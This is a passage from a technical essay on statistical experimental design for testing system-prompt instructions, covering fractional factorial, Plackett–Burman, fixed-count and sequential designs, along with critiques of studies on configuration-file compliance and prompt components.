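A fractional design requires fewer versions, which helps most when each version takes a lot of work to prepare. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* describes ENACT, an experiment that tested six changes to the written feedback that accompanies clinical audits. For logistical reasons, the researchers used a half-fraction, randomly assigning 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff to 32 of the 64 possible versions.

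A fraction doesn't reduce the number of responses needed for a given precision. In *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, Chen (2026) found that, on average, fractions gave no gain in estimated precision over full factorials of the same total size. If the shop collects 5,600 responses, it gets about the same standard errors from eight versions as from 128, but only the eight-version design has aliasing. Since a script can assemble the prompts, the full factorial is usually the better choice for seven instructions.

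The main exception is when the shop wants to test every version on the same messages, so that differences in difficulty cancel. With 700 messages, eight versions require 5,600 responses and 128 versions require 89,600. But the shop can cover all 128 versions with about 5,600 responses by using different fractions for different messages. Changing the signs of the four generators, for example to D = −AB, gives sixteen eight-run fractions that together include every version. The shop can randomly assign about 44 messages to each fraction and run each message on its fraction's eight versions. Differences in difficulty still cancel within each message. Each pairwise interaction adds to the estimate of a main effect in half of the fractions and subtracts from it in the other half, so it averages out over all the messages.

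### Prompts that make no sense

Some combinations of instructions are impossible or absurd. For example, if E read "Cite the relevant policy page, even if this exceeds the word limit above," any prompt with E but not A would refer to a limit that didn't exist.

Minitab's *What is a factorial design?* suggests changing the signs of the generators to avoid an impractical run, such as one with every factor at its high level. Changing signs can't remove a bad combination of two instructions, because all the fractions discussed here include every combination of any two. The shop has to rewrite E so that it makes sense without A, or treat A and E as a single factor with three levels: neither line, A alone, or both. Lauziere and colleagues did something similar with alternative instruction texts, placing them in one group from which each prompt could take at most one.

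Grouping also makes long prompts manageable. A developer could sort the 39 instructions in a typical configuration file into seven topics and test each topic as one factor. If the shop groups A and B, the effect of the pair on short replies is 85 − 20 = 65 points, and their interaction is no longer counted in the estimated effect of D. But a group can hide a harmful instruction. In the earlier experiment with A, E and I, adding A and I to a prompt that already had E raised the success rate from 77% to 80%. The shop would probably keep both, although adding only instruction I would have raised the rate to 83%.

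A maintainer should keep the remaining lines in their original order, because deleting a line from the real prompt would shift the others in the same way. Shuffling the lines for each response would test whether an instruction works in any position. But seven lines have 5,040 possible orders, and shuffling them would break any reference to a line "above".

### Prompts that nobody would deploy

As in a full factorial, the average run in a fraction includes only about half of the tested instructions. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which each prompt may contain only a fixed number of components because long prompts can impair a model's reasoning. Its designs keep to this limit, which ordinary fractions break, and include each component and each pair of components about equally often. The shop could use the same method to include most of its instructions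 in every run, such as nine of the eleven. It could not then measure dilution, the weakening effect of every extra line, because all the prompts would have the same number of lines.

A simpler method is to decide at random, for every response, whether to include each instruction. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) proposes designs like this, where the experimenter sets the probabilities. If the shop includes each of its eleven instructions with a probability of 90%, the average prompt has about ten of them, and 31% of the prompts have all eleven.

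The estimated effect of A on short replies would then be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5 points, because B is present 90% of the time. This is much closer to the leave-one-out effect of 5 points than to the main effect of 32.5, but it still includes some of the gain that appears when B is missing. But only a tenth of the responses come from prompts without A, so the variance rises from 4σ²/N to about 11σ²/N, and detecting a 3-point effect takes about 15,600 responses instead of 5,600.

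### McMillan's study of configuration files

McMillan faced several of these problems in the study that used configuration files to tell Claude Code to begin every function with the comment "// @tracked". A script could detect the comment reliably, but adding a fixed comment is a simple test of compliance, so the results may not apply to instructions that require judgment.

McMillan kept this instruction the same and varied four things around it: the length of the main file (four levels), the position of the instruction (five), the number of files (three) and whether a second file contradicted it (two). Of the 120 combinations, 20 are impossible because a contradiction between files requires a second file. McMillan tested 24 conditions.

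| Block | Conditions |
|---|---|
| One feature at a time, starting from a reference file | 11 |
| Length and position together | 4 |
| Length and number of files together | 4 |
| Contradiction and position together | 4 |
| No configuration file | 1 |

The reference condition was a single 250-line file with the instruction at the top and no contradiction. Each condition had 50 sessions, ten on each of five coding tasks, for a total of 1,200 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another 450 sessions used a second codebase or the models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

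McMillan calls this a fractional factorial design, but its first block tests one factor at a time. In a classical fractional factorial design, every run contributes to the estimate of every main effect. Here, the comparison of file lengths used 50 sessions per length. Balancing the lengths over all 1,150 sessions that had a file would have given about 287 sessions per length and more than halved the standard error of a difference. In exchange, the comparison has no aliasing, because everything else stays the same, but it measures the effect of length only in the reference file. The other blocks check whether some effects change elsewhere, but they cover only three of the six possible pairs of features.

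McMillan analyzed the data with *mixed-effects* logistic regression, which estimates effects in log-odds and gives each session and each task its own baseline. Too many combinations were missing to fit all four features in one model, so McMillan fitted separate models to the blocks. In simulations, the power to detect a 15-point change in compliance was at least 98% for every feature. For a 10-point change it was 99% for position and contradiction, 82% for the number of files and 70% for length.

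| Feature | Compliance at each level | p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (25, 100, 250, 500 lines) | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | 0.16 | 0.096 |
| Position (top to bottom) | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | 0.83 | none |
| Number of files (one, two, four) | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | 0.19 | none |
| Contradiction (absent, present) | 63.7%, 64.1% | 0.76 | 0.053 |

None of the four features or the three interactions had a detectable effect. The 67.7% figure appears three times because all three comparisons use the same 50 reference sessions. If those sessions did unusually well by chance, every other position would look worse than the top of the file, which is the pattern in the table.

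A *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data if there is an effect, averaged over a range of plausible sizes, divided by their probability if there is none. The value of 0.053 for contradiction means that the data are about 19 times as probable without an effect. For length, they are about 10 times as probable. Under the least favorable assumptions McMillan tried, both ratios fell to about 5 to 1. Because the Bayesian model represents length by a single slope, the length result is evidence against a steady rise or fall with length, but not against a peak at medium length.

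The results for position and number of files have no such support. Compliance was 6.0 points lower with four files than with one, with a margin of about 6 points on either side, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of about 12 points. McMillan's conclusion that the results rule out effects larger than about 6 points is therefore too strong. The real uncertainty is probably even greater, because the margin is close to what one gets by treating every function as independent.

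The clearest pattern, which McMillan had not planned to test, was that compliance fell over the course of a session. Each function the agent wrote had 5.6% lower odds of including the comment than the one before it (95% interval 4.9% to 6.3%). At that rate, a compliance of 80% would fall to about 69% after ten more functions. The decline was steep on one of the three tasks that produced many functions, moderate on another and absent on the third. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, which means that much of the decline happened early.

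The same downward trend appeared on the second codebase and with Opus 4.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause is less clear because McMillan did not control the order in which the agent wrote its functions. Later functions were often of a different kind from earlier ones, and some kinds had consistently higher compliance. To separate the effects of order and kind, an experimenter would have to assign the same functions in different orders.

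## Plackett–Burman and other screening designs

With the standard fractions described so far, the shop needs 16 runs to estimate the main effects of all 11 instructions. A *Plackett–Burman design* needs only 12. Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published these designs in 1946 to measure the effects of many factors as precisely as possible with few experiments, assuming that interactions were negligible. The number of runs is a multiple of four, and N runs can handle up to N − 1 factors. Forty runs would therefore be enough for 39 instructions, the median number in the configuration files Chakrabarti studied.

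Experimenters mostly use these designs for *screening*, which means running a small first experiment to find the few factors with large effects. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, note that missing a real effect is often worse than a false alarm, because experimenters don't study the missed factor again. A miss is worse still when a maintainer is pruning a prompt, because they might delete the missed instruction.

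### Eleven instructions in twelve runs

The first row of the twelve-run design is + + − + + + − − − + −. Each of the next ten rows shifts the signs one place to the right and moves the last sign to the front. The final row is all minuses, which gives a prompt with none of the eleven instructions.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | Replies under 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
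| 1 | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | 85% |
| 2 | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | 80% |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | 80% |
| 4 | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | 80% |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | 20% |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | 20% |
| 7 | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | 80% |
| 8 | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | 85% |
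| 9 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | 85% |
| 10 | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | 80% |
| 11 | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | 80% |
| 12 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | 20% |

The last column again assumes that only the two length instructions, A and B, affect length.

Each instruction is present in six runs and absent in six. The columns are *orthogonal*, meaning that multiplying any two of them sign by sign gives six pluses and six minuses. For example, A and B are both present in runs 1, 8 and 9 and both absent in runs 5, 6 and 12, and each appears without the other in three runs. Each instruction's main effect therefore cancels out of the estimates for the others. The six runs with A average 82.5% and the six without it average 50%, which gives the correct effect of 32.5 points.

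### How one interaction spreads over nine estimates

In the eight-run fraction, the whole −27.5-point interaction between A and B appeared as an effect of D. In the twelve-run design, part of it enters the estimate for every instruction outside the pair, which is called *partial aliasing*. For example, multiplying the signs of A and B gives a column that matches C's in four runs and differs from it in eight, so their correlation is (4 − 8)/12 = −1/3. The estimate for C therefore includes a third of the interaction, with its sign reversed.

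| Instructions | True main effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| C, D, E, G, H, K | 0 | +9.2 |
| F, I, J | 0 | −9.2 |

Woods and Lewis compare this with the 16-run fractional factorial design for eleven factors, where an interaction biases at most one main effect, but by the interaction's full size. The biases are usually smaller in larger Plackett–Burman designs. With 39 instructions in 40 runs, the interaction between A and B would bias each of the other 37 estimates, typically by about 4.5 points up or down.

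Each estimate in the twelve-run design also picks up bias from 45 interactions. If the interactions were typically 1 point in size, with random signs, their combined bias would typically be √45/3, or about 2.2 points, which is close to the 3-point effects the shop wants to detect. The software described in *MOODE* (2024) can search for alternative designs that balance precision against this bias.

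Dilution causes a different error. Every run has exactly six instructions except the last, which is the empty prompt, so the design can detect dilution only by comparing the other runs with that one. If every instruction takes 1 point off the effect of each of the others, all eleven estimates will be 2.5 points too high, but their ranking will still be correct.

### Are instructions suitable for screening?

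Screening relies on *sparsity*, the assumption that a few effects account for most of the variation between runs. JMP's *Principles and Guidelines for Experimental Design* recommends at least twice as many runs as there are effects likely to be significant, so twelve runs are enough for about six. According to *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (2018), as long as no more than four factors are important, an analyst can ignore the others and still recover nearly all the important information about those that matter.

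*Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs* (Xu, Phoa and Wong, 2008) describes the property that makes this work. Any three columns of the twelve-run design contain all eight combinations of the three factors. Any four columns are enough to estimate four main effects and all six pairwise interactions, provided that higher-order interactions are negligible. For A, E and I, the twelve runs include four of the eight combinations once and the other four twice. If no other instruction mattered, the shop would have a full factorial for these three without having chosen them in advance.

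Whether a prompt is sparse depends on the outcome being measured. Few instructions are likely to affect whether a reply cites the policy page, apart from E itself and perhaps the word limit. A broad outcome, such as whether the assistant solved the problem, is less likely to be sparse because many instructions could each contribute a point or two. With enough replies, even tiny effects become statistically significant, so JMP recommends thinking of sparsity as a search for the largest effects.

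Screening also relies on heredity, the assumption that two factors interact only if both have main effects (strong heredity) or at least one does (weak heredity). Woods and Lewis cite industrial experiments in which strong heredity seems to fail. It also failed in An and colleagues' experiment, where telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept the user's reality had almost no main effect but interacted strongly with the system prompt. Weak heredity held there because the system prompt had a main effect, and it is the safer assumption for prompts.

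Even under weak heredity, a maintainer who drops every instruction with a small main effect can miss an important interaction. For example, a screening experiment that measured problems solved would rank the word limit near the bottom, although removing it from the complete prompt gained 3 points in the earlier experiment on A, E and I.

### Standard errors and the randomization-based account

Suppose the shop tests all twelve versions on the same 467 messages, for about 5,600 responses in total. If the responses are treated as independent, the standard error is about 1 point for each effect on short replies. The nine false effects of 9.2 points are almost nine standard errors from zero, so all eleven instructions would be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

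*Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (Chang and Li, 2026) bases its analysis on random assignment rather than a regression model. In the shop's experiment, each message would have twelve *potential outcomes*, one for each version of the prompt. The effect of an instruction on a message is the average outcome over the six versions with it minus the average over the six without it. If the shop assigns each message at random to one version, it observes only one of that message's twelve outcomes, but the difference between the average observed outcomes with and without the instruction is an unbiased estimate of its average effect across messages.

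The estimated variance is (4/N²) × Σ s²ⱼ/nⱼ, where N is the number of runs, nⱼ is the number of messages in run j, and s²ⱼ is the variance of their scores. Each run needs at least two messages. With equal groups, this formula is equivalent to the 4σ²/N used earlier, where N was the number of responses. The estimate tends to be too high if the instruction's effect differs between messages.

Chang and Li also describe a method that goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher. The analyst assumes specific effects that are the same for every message, fills in the missing outcomes, and tests the assumed effects by repeating the random assignment many times by computer. The confidence interval contains the effects that this test doesn't reject.

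Neither method removes aliasing. Chang and Li define an effect as a contrast among the runs in the design, so by their definition C has a true effect of +9.2 points on short replies. One of the experiments they reanalyze used twelve runs to test eleven factors in the production of liposomes, tiny capsules that carry a drug. The original analysis found that four factors affected the size of the capsules, but in the reanalysis the intervals for all eleven exclude zero. The six smallest effects were between 19 and 46, and the largest was 402. A single interaction would be enough to produce any one of the six, and it would need to be between 57 and 137, depending on the effect.

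The main problem for a team that can run every message through all twelve prompts is telling main effects from interactions. The team doesn't have the missing outcomes that this theory deals with.

### Half-normal plots and Lenth's method

In many factory experiments, each run produces only one measurement, so there is no direct measure of random error. *Augmented Half Normal Effects Plots* (Grömping, 2015) explains two common solutions. The first is Daniel's *half-normal plot*, which ranks the estimated effects by absolute size and plots them against the sizes expected from random error alone. Effects that are only noise lie roughly on a straight line through zero, and real effects lie above it.

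In the shop's results, nine effects have an absolute size of about 9 points and none is close to zero. Noise alone would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the shop could at least tell from the plot that something had distorted the estimates.

The second solution is a calculation that Lenth (1989), in *Quick and Easy Analysis of Unreplicated Factorials*, introduced. It estimates the random error from the effects themselves, on the assumption that most of them are zero:

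1. Multiply the median absolute effect by 1.5. For the shop, this gives 1.5 × 9.17 = 13.75 points.
2. Discard any effect larger than 2.5 times this number, here 34.4, and repeat the first step with the rest. No effect is that large, so the result is still 13.75.
3. Multiply by a value from the t-distribution with a third as many degrees of freedom as there are effects. For eleven effects this is about 2.9, which gives a margin of about 40 points.

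A and B, at 32.5 points, fall short of the margin, so Lenth's method finds no significant instructions. The method treats the leaked interaction as random error. Grömping reports that critics consider the multiplier in the third step too conservative, and uses simulated values instead. For 15 effects, these lower the multiplier from 2.57 to 2.16. A similar reduction here would leave A and B close to the margin.

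The shop has hundreds of responses per run, so it can measure random error directly, but only the error from sources it varies. Grömping describes an industrial experiment in which the engineers repeated their runs without resetting one source of variation because they were sure it was negligible. That source turned out to be very strong, and the experiment produced no useful results. The shop would risk the same failure if it generated its 467 responses per run from only ten customer messages.

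### Regression with selection

According to *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (2017), experimenters used these designs only to estimate main effects until 1992, when Hamada and Wu published a way to find interactions as well. Xu and colleagues describe its three steps:

1. Estimate the main effects and select the significant ones.
2. Consider the selected effects together with every pairwise interaction that involves at least one of them. Add terms one at a time, as long as each improves the fit significantly.
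3. Reconsider all the main effects alongside the terms selected so far, and repeat the last two steps until the selection stops changing.

Suppose the shop starts with A and B, which stand out on the half-normal plot. Together they explain 74% of the variation between the twelve runs. Nineteen interactions involve A or B, and adding the A×B interaction explains the remaining 26%. Its column is uncorrelated with the columns for the other 18, so choosing which interaction to add is unusually easy.

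The 11 main effects alone would also fit the data perfectly, because an average and 11 effects can fit any 12 results. The analyst prefers the three-term model because it is simpler, but that preference relies entirely on sparsity, the assumption that only a few effects matter. With 11 main effects and 55 pairwise interactions, there are 45,760 possible three-term models, and several may fit noisy data about equally well.

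Xu and colleagues give a real example, a twelve-run experiment on how long repaired metal castings last. Its factor letters are unrelated to the shop's instructions. The original analysis found that F had a positive effect and D had a weaker negative effect, which contradicted earlier work on D. Hamada and Wu's method replaced D with an interaction between F and G, which raised the share of variation explained from 59% to 89%. The estimate for D had included a third of this interaction.

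Subtracting that third changes D's coefficient from −0.258 to −0.105. The standard error is about 0.075, so the coefficient's true sign is uncertain. G had only a small main effect, so an analysis that assumed strong heredity would probably have missed the interaction.

### Follow-up runs

The shop can test its explanation by running twelve more versions with every sign reversed. As with the eight-run fraction, this keeps pairwise interactions from biasing the estimates of the main effects. The combined 24 runs have resolution IV, while the smallest standard fraction with that resolution for this many instructions has 32 runs. They also include the complete prompt, which the first twelve do not.

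Woods and Lewis describe another 24-run design that is easier to interpret. It consists of the empty prompt, the complete prompt, eleven prompts with one instruction each, and eleven prompts that each lack one instruction. A's effect would be 60 points when it is added to the empty prompt and 5 points when it is removed from the complete prompt. Pairwise interactions do not affect the average of these two effects, 32.5. Half their difference, (5 − 60)/2 = −27.5, is the sum of A's pairwise interactions if three-way and higher interactions are negligible. But each estimate uses only four of the 24 runs, so the same precision requires six times as many responses as in the reversed Plackett–Burman design.

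If the shop only wants to know whether to delete A or B, four versions are enough: the complete prompt, the prompt without A, the prompt without B, and the prompt without either.

### More instructions than runs

A *supersaturated design* has too few runs to estimate every main effect separately. Woods and Lewis credit Lin with a method of constructing one from half of a Plackett–Burman design. The shop could keep only the six runs without K (1, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 12) and use them to test the other ten instructions.

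Each main effect's estimate now includes part of the other main effects, because every pair of columns has a correlation of +1/3 or −1/3. The three remaining runs with D average 81.7% short replies and the three without it average 41.7%, so D appears to add 40 percentage points. G also appears to add 40, although neither instruction affects length. A and B appear to add 43.3 points each. A developer looking only at these averages would have no good reason to choose A and B over D and G.

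Statisticians have disagreed about whether to use such designs. Woods and Lewis cite evidence that they work when only a few factors matter and those have large main effects. They are most useful when each run is very expensive. Assembling a new version of a prompt takes almost no effort, so a developer with ten instructions has little reason to save six runs this way.

### Fifteen components, three at a time

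A *fixed-count design* includes the same number of components in every run. The same constraint arises in drug screening, where one test well can hold only a few compounds. Xie and colleagues tested their method on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

They chose 15 common prompt components. Fourteen were instructions: think step by step, act as an expert mathematician, read carefully, restate the problem, watch the units, estimate the answer first, organize the data in a table, show all arithmetic, set up equations, solve each part separately, be concise, verify the answer, double-check each step, or end with a summary. The fifteenth was a worked example. They used one wording for each component and always kept the components in the same order.

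Every prompt contained three of the 15 components, which allows 455 combinations. Each design used 21 of them, and the model answered the same 200 problems under every prompt at temperature zero. In a balanced design, each component appeared in four or five prompts. Each design lacked at least 42 of the 105 possible pairs of components, so the search covered only main effects.

The method needs a rough estimate of the effect sizes, so Xie and colleagues first ran a pilot with an empty prompt and with each component alone, using 50 problems per prompt, or 800 answers in all. They used the results to simulate experiments and tune the balance between including every component equally often and including every pair equally often. Because they didn't know how many components mattered, they produced three designs, tuned for three, four and five active components.

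They compared these with an untuned version and several other designs, analyzing each set of 21 scores both with Lasso, to select components, and with an ordinary regression on all 15 components. Finally, for each design, they combined the three components with the highest estimates into a prompt and tested it on new problems, against a baseline of about 83% with no components.

| Design | Selected by Lasso | Significant in full regression | Change in accuracy with the top three (points) |
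|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for three | 8 | 3 | 0 or below |
| Tuned for four | 5 | 4 | +1.1 ± 1.3 |
| Tuned for five | 4 | 0 | +1.8 ± 1.6 |
| Untuned | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Minimal correlation between components | 2 | 2 | 0 or below |
| Balanced pairs only | 1 | 1 | 0 or below |
| Prompts as different as possible | 2 | 2 | 0 or below |
| Greedy construction | 4 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Random | 3 | 1 | +1.1 ± 1.3 |

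The margins are one standard error. Another design balanced only how often each component appeared. It selected nothing, and Xie and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

The harmful components were easy to find. Setting up equations and organizing the data in a table had strongly negative estimates in all three tuned designs, and the equations component was significant even in the random design. For eight of the nine designs, prompts made of the three components with the lowest estimates scored 4.2 to 7.1 points below the baseline. The exception was the design tuned for three, although its model had fitted the original 21 scores best.

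The experiment needed the baseline to show that these components were harmful. When every prompt has exactly three components, adding one means leaving out another, so the estimates only compare components with each other, and in a balanced design they sum to zero. If all 15 components had lowered accuracy by the same amount, every estimate would have been zero.

The evidence for helpful components is much weaker. The designs tuned for three and four both favored thinking step by step and solving each part separately. But the largest gain on new problems, 1.8 points, is slightly more than one standard error from zero. Confirming a gain of that size would take about 3,400 problems by Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, and the benchmark's test set has only about 1,000.

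Xie and colleagues conclude that their tuned designs performed best, and write that each found three or four components that passed both analyses. In their results table, however, the design tuned for five found none. That design still had the largest gain on new problems, and the random design did as well as the one tuned for four. The tuned method produced three sets of 21 prompts and every other method produced one, so luck in the choice of prompts could explain much of the ranking.

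The study shows that 21 prompts can be enough to find a component that lowers a small model's score by several points on one kind of task. A larger model might set up equations without losing accuracy, and harder problems would leave more room for helpful components to raise accuracy. The results are also weak evidence about long system prompts, because no prompt in the main experiment had more than three components.

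## Sequential testing

The experiments described so far fix the number of responses in advance, but a developer can usually watch the results come in. If the answer is clear early, stopping then saves responses, and early results can show which instructions need more testing. A *sequential test* uses a stopping rule that accounts for repeated checking. Without such a rule, repeated checking makes false findings much more common.

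### Repeated checks and false findings

Suppose instruction A has no effect. The shop compares the prompts with and without it after every 100 messages and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Each check adds another chance of a false finding. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated the overall risk for equally spaced checks and the stricter threshold that would bring that risk back to 5%.

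| Number of checks | Chance of a false finding at p < 0.05 | Threshold that keeps the overall risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Checking one experiment ten times as data accumulate, at the 5% significance level each time, gives a 19% risk of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Ten separate experiments would give a higher risk, 40%, because they don't reuse data from earlier checks. With 100 checks of one experiment, the risk is 37%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that someone who checks continuously and indefinitely is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

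The stricter thresholds work only if the experimenter chooses the number of checks beforehand. In one of Pocock's examples, 31 of 59 lymphoma patients responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to another, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. But this was the last of five checks, so the threshold was 0.016 and the result was not significant.

Using the same threshold at every check makes the final check stricter than it needs to be. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it at each later check. The plan for a trial in intensive care, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, uses thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37% at three checks. The two extra checks raise the number of patients needed from 546 to 560.

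The same increase would lengthen the shop's paired test of a 3-point effect from 1,830 messages to about 1,880. The shop could then stop after about 630 messages if the difference was already at least 5.8 points. But if the true effect is 3 points, every test that stops there will show an effect of at least 5.8 points, almost twice the true size.

### Wald's test for a compliance rate

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, which factories used for quality control in the Second World War, allows a check after every response. Suppose the shop will keep the current wording of E ("Cite the relevant policy page") if 90% of replies comply, but rewrite it if only 80% do. After each reply, it takes the probability of that result at a compliance rate of 90%, divides it by the probability at 80%, and adds the logarithm to a running total:

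- A reply with a citation adds ln(0.90/0.80) = +0.118.
- A reply without one adds ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.693.

If the shop accepts a 5% risk of error in either direction, it stops testing when the total reaches ±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±2.94. It keeps the wording at +2.94 and rewrites it at −2.94. Twenty-five citations in a row are just enough to reach the upper limit, and five missing citations in a row reach the lower one.

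| True compliance | Average number of replies | Chance of keeping the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 5% |
| 85.5% | 106 | 50% |
| 90% | 72 | 95% |
| 95% | 38 | almost 100% |

These figures come from Wald's approximations, which are slightly too low because the total usually overshoots the limit. A test with the same error rates but a fixed number of replies would need about 133. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that when either hypothesis is true, no test with the same error rates needs fewer replies on average than the sequential test.

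*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, uses this method to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, with error rates of 5% and 10%. It reports an average of 52 trials if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse, compared with 109 for a test with a fixed number of trials. Wald's formula gives about 54 trials in both cases, a saving of about half rather than the 69% reported for an agent that has got worse.

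The test is slowest when the true rate lies between the rates in the two hypotheses. It always stops eventually, although *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* says it may never stop in this case. At a true rate of 85.5%, roughly one test in twenty would take more than 300 replies. The shop can set a maximum number of replies in advance and treat a test that reaches it as undecided.

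### E-values

Wald's test needs two specific hypotheses. An *e-value* is a more general measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One can think of it as the winnings from a bet.

To test instruction A, the shop compares the prompts with and without A, using only messages where exactly one of them solves the problem, as in the sign test. It starts with an imaginary dollar and repeatedly bets a seventh of its current money that the next such message will favor the prompt without A. A win multiplies its money by 8/7 and a loss by 6/7. If A has no effect, wins and losses are equally likely and the two multipliers average 1, so the shop can expect to make money only if A does harm.

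The e-value is the amount of money the shop has now. In the earlier example, twelve messages favored the prompt without A and nine favored the prompt with it, so the e-value is (8/7)¹² × (6/7)⁹ = 1.24, which is almost no evidence.

The shop can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the e-value reaches 20. If A has no effect, the game is fair, so a gambler who starts with $1 and stops on reaching $20 finishes with at most $1 on average. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%. This holds however often the shop checks the results and whatever its reason for stopping. The shop can also collect more data after a disappointing result and continue from the same e-value.

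The size of the bet affects how fast the evidence grows but not whether the test is valid. Betting a seventh is best if removing A gains 3 points and the two prompts disagree on 21% of messages, as they did in the example. If the shop wants to detect an effect in either direction, it can put half of its dollar on each. The e-value then takes about 1,700 messages on average to reach 20. About two thirds of such tests reach 20 within 1,830 messages, whereas an ordinary test planned for that number has 80% power. The shop loses some power but can stop whenever it likes.

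### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build one by betting separately against every possible value of a model's accuracy. They drop a value when its e-value reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening to the true value. The remaining values form the interval.

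These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. The table shows the margins for the shop's paired comparison. They come from a common type of confidence sequence, which the shop has tuned to be narrowest at about 400 messages.

| Messages | Ordinary 95% interval (points) | Confidence sequence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 | ±15 |
| 400 | ±4.5 | ±7.0 |
| 1,600 | ±2.2 | ±3.6 |

An experimenter can also use early results to choose which items to test next. *CELEUS* (2026) favors items whose results are hard to predict and corrects for their higher chance of selection. It reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer graded items than other methods. The model still has to answer every item in the pool, so the method reduces only the grading, which helps most when people do it. Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing items uniformly at random sometimes worked better than their adaptive rules.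 Zhou and colleagues add that a tester who picks difficult cases without known selection probabilities can't draw conclusions about average performance.

### The DeepSeek prompt experiment

In *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026) used e-values in an experiment on prompts for deepseek-v4pro. The model's task was to prove that the sample mean is the most precise unbiased estimator of the mean of a normal distribution, and they varied four features of the prompt.

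| Feature | Levels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the role statement | After or before the problem | Effect of interest |
| Mathematical formulas | Included or not | Effect of interest |
| Length | Long or short | Nuisance factor |
| Role description | Precise or vague | Nuisance factor |

A *nuisance factor* is one that may affect the response but that the experimenter is not studying. Each of the eight batches contained all 16 combinations once, for a total of 128 responses. This balance keeps the nuisance factors' effects out of the two estimates of interest. A fixed set of rules gave one point for each of six steps in the proof, and the final response was this score minus one point per 1,000 tokens used.

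Yu and colleagues used the null hypothesis that the combined size of the two effects, √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²), was at least 0.5, rather than the usual null hypothesis of no effect. Rejecting their hypothesis means concluding that both effects are small.

The reversed null hypothesis suits decisions about dropping instructions, because the 5% limit then applies to the error of dropping one that matters. With an ordinary null hypothesis, a developer might drop an instruction because its effect was not significant, which is more likely in a smaller experiment. A small experiment will usually fail to reject the reversed hypothesis, so the instruction stays. The developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the data.

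The e-value for each batch is the probability of the observed effects if both true effects were zero, divided by their probability if the combined size were exactly 0.5. Yu and colleagues multiplied the e-values of successive batches. The product reached about 23 after the fourth batch, so they could reject the null hypothesis after 64 responses. On all 128 responses, the estimated effects were +0.283 for including formulas and −0.055 for putting the role statement after the problem, with a combined size of 0.288. An ordinary test also rejected this reversed null hypothesis (p = 0.014).

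Yu and colleagues conclude that the two features are probably not worth optimizing for similar tasks. Their threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a difference of a full point on the scoring scale, not roughly half a point as they describe it, because they coded the levels as −1 and +1, which makes each estimate half the difference between the two levels. Including formulas raised the response by about 0.57 points, so a developer who cares about half a point could not justify dropping them on this evidence.

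They compared their design with three others, both on the DeepSeek responses and in 1,000 simulated experiments of up to eight batches.

| Design | E-value on DeepSeek responses | Average batches before stopping (simulation, small effects) | False rejections (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and balanced | 23, rejected after batch 4 | 1.4 | 5.8% |
| Random | Near 0, not rejected | 7.7 | 3.8% |
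| Adapted to the current estimates | 5.2, not rejected | 5.4 | 0.2% |
| Adapted, with bets that also follow the estimates | Near 0, not rejected | 8.0 | 19.6% |

The comparison on real responses ran each design only once, so chance may explain the gap between 23 and 5.2. The simulation is better evidence, but it puts the random design at a disadvantage, because that design used intermediate values of the two factors of interest instead of only the extremes. That alone cuts the information per response to a third. An instruction is either present or absent, so a random design would lose much less information in a test of a system prompt.

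The experiment used only one proof, so it can't show whether formulas matter for other problems. The 5% guarantee also assumes normally distributed errors with a known variance. A whole-number score from 0 to 6, minus a token penalty, may be far from normal, especially if most answers get full marks.

### Finding instructions by splitting groups

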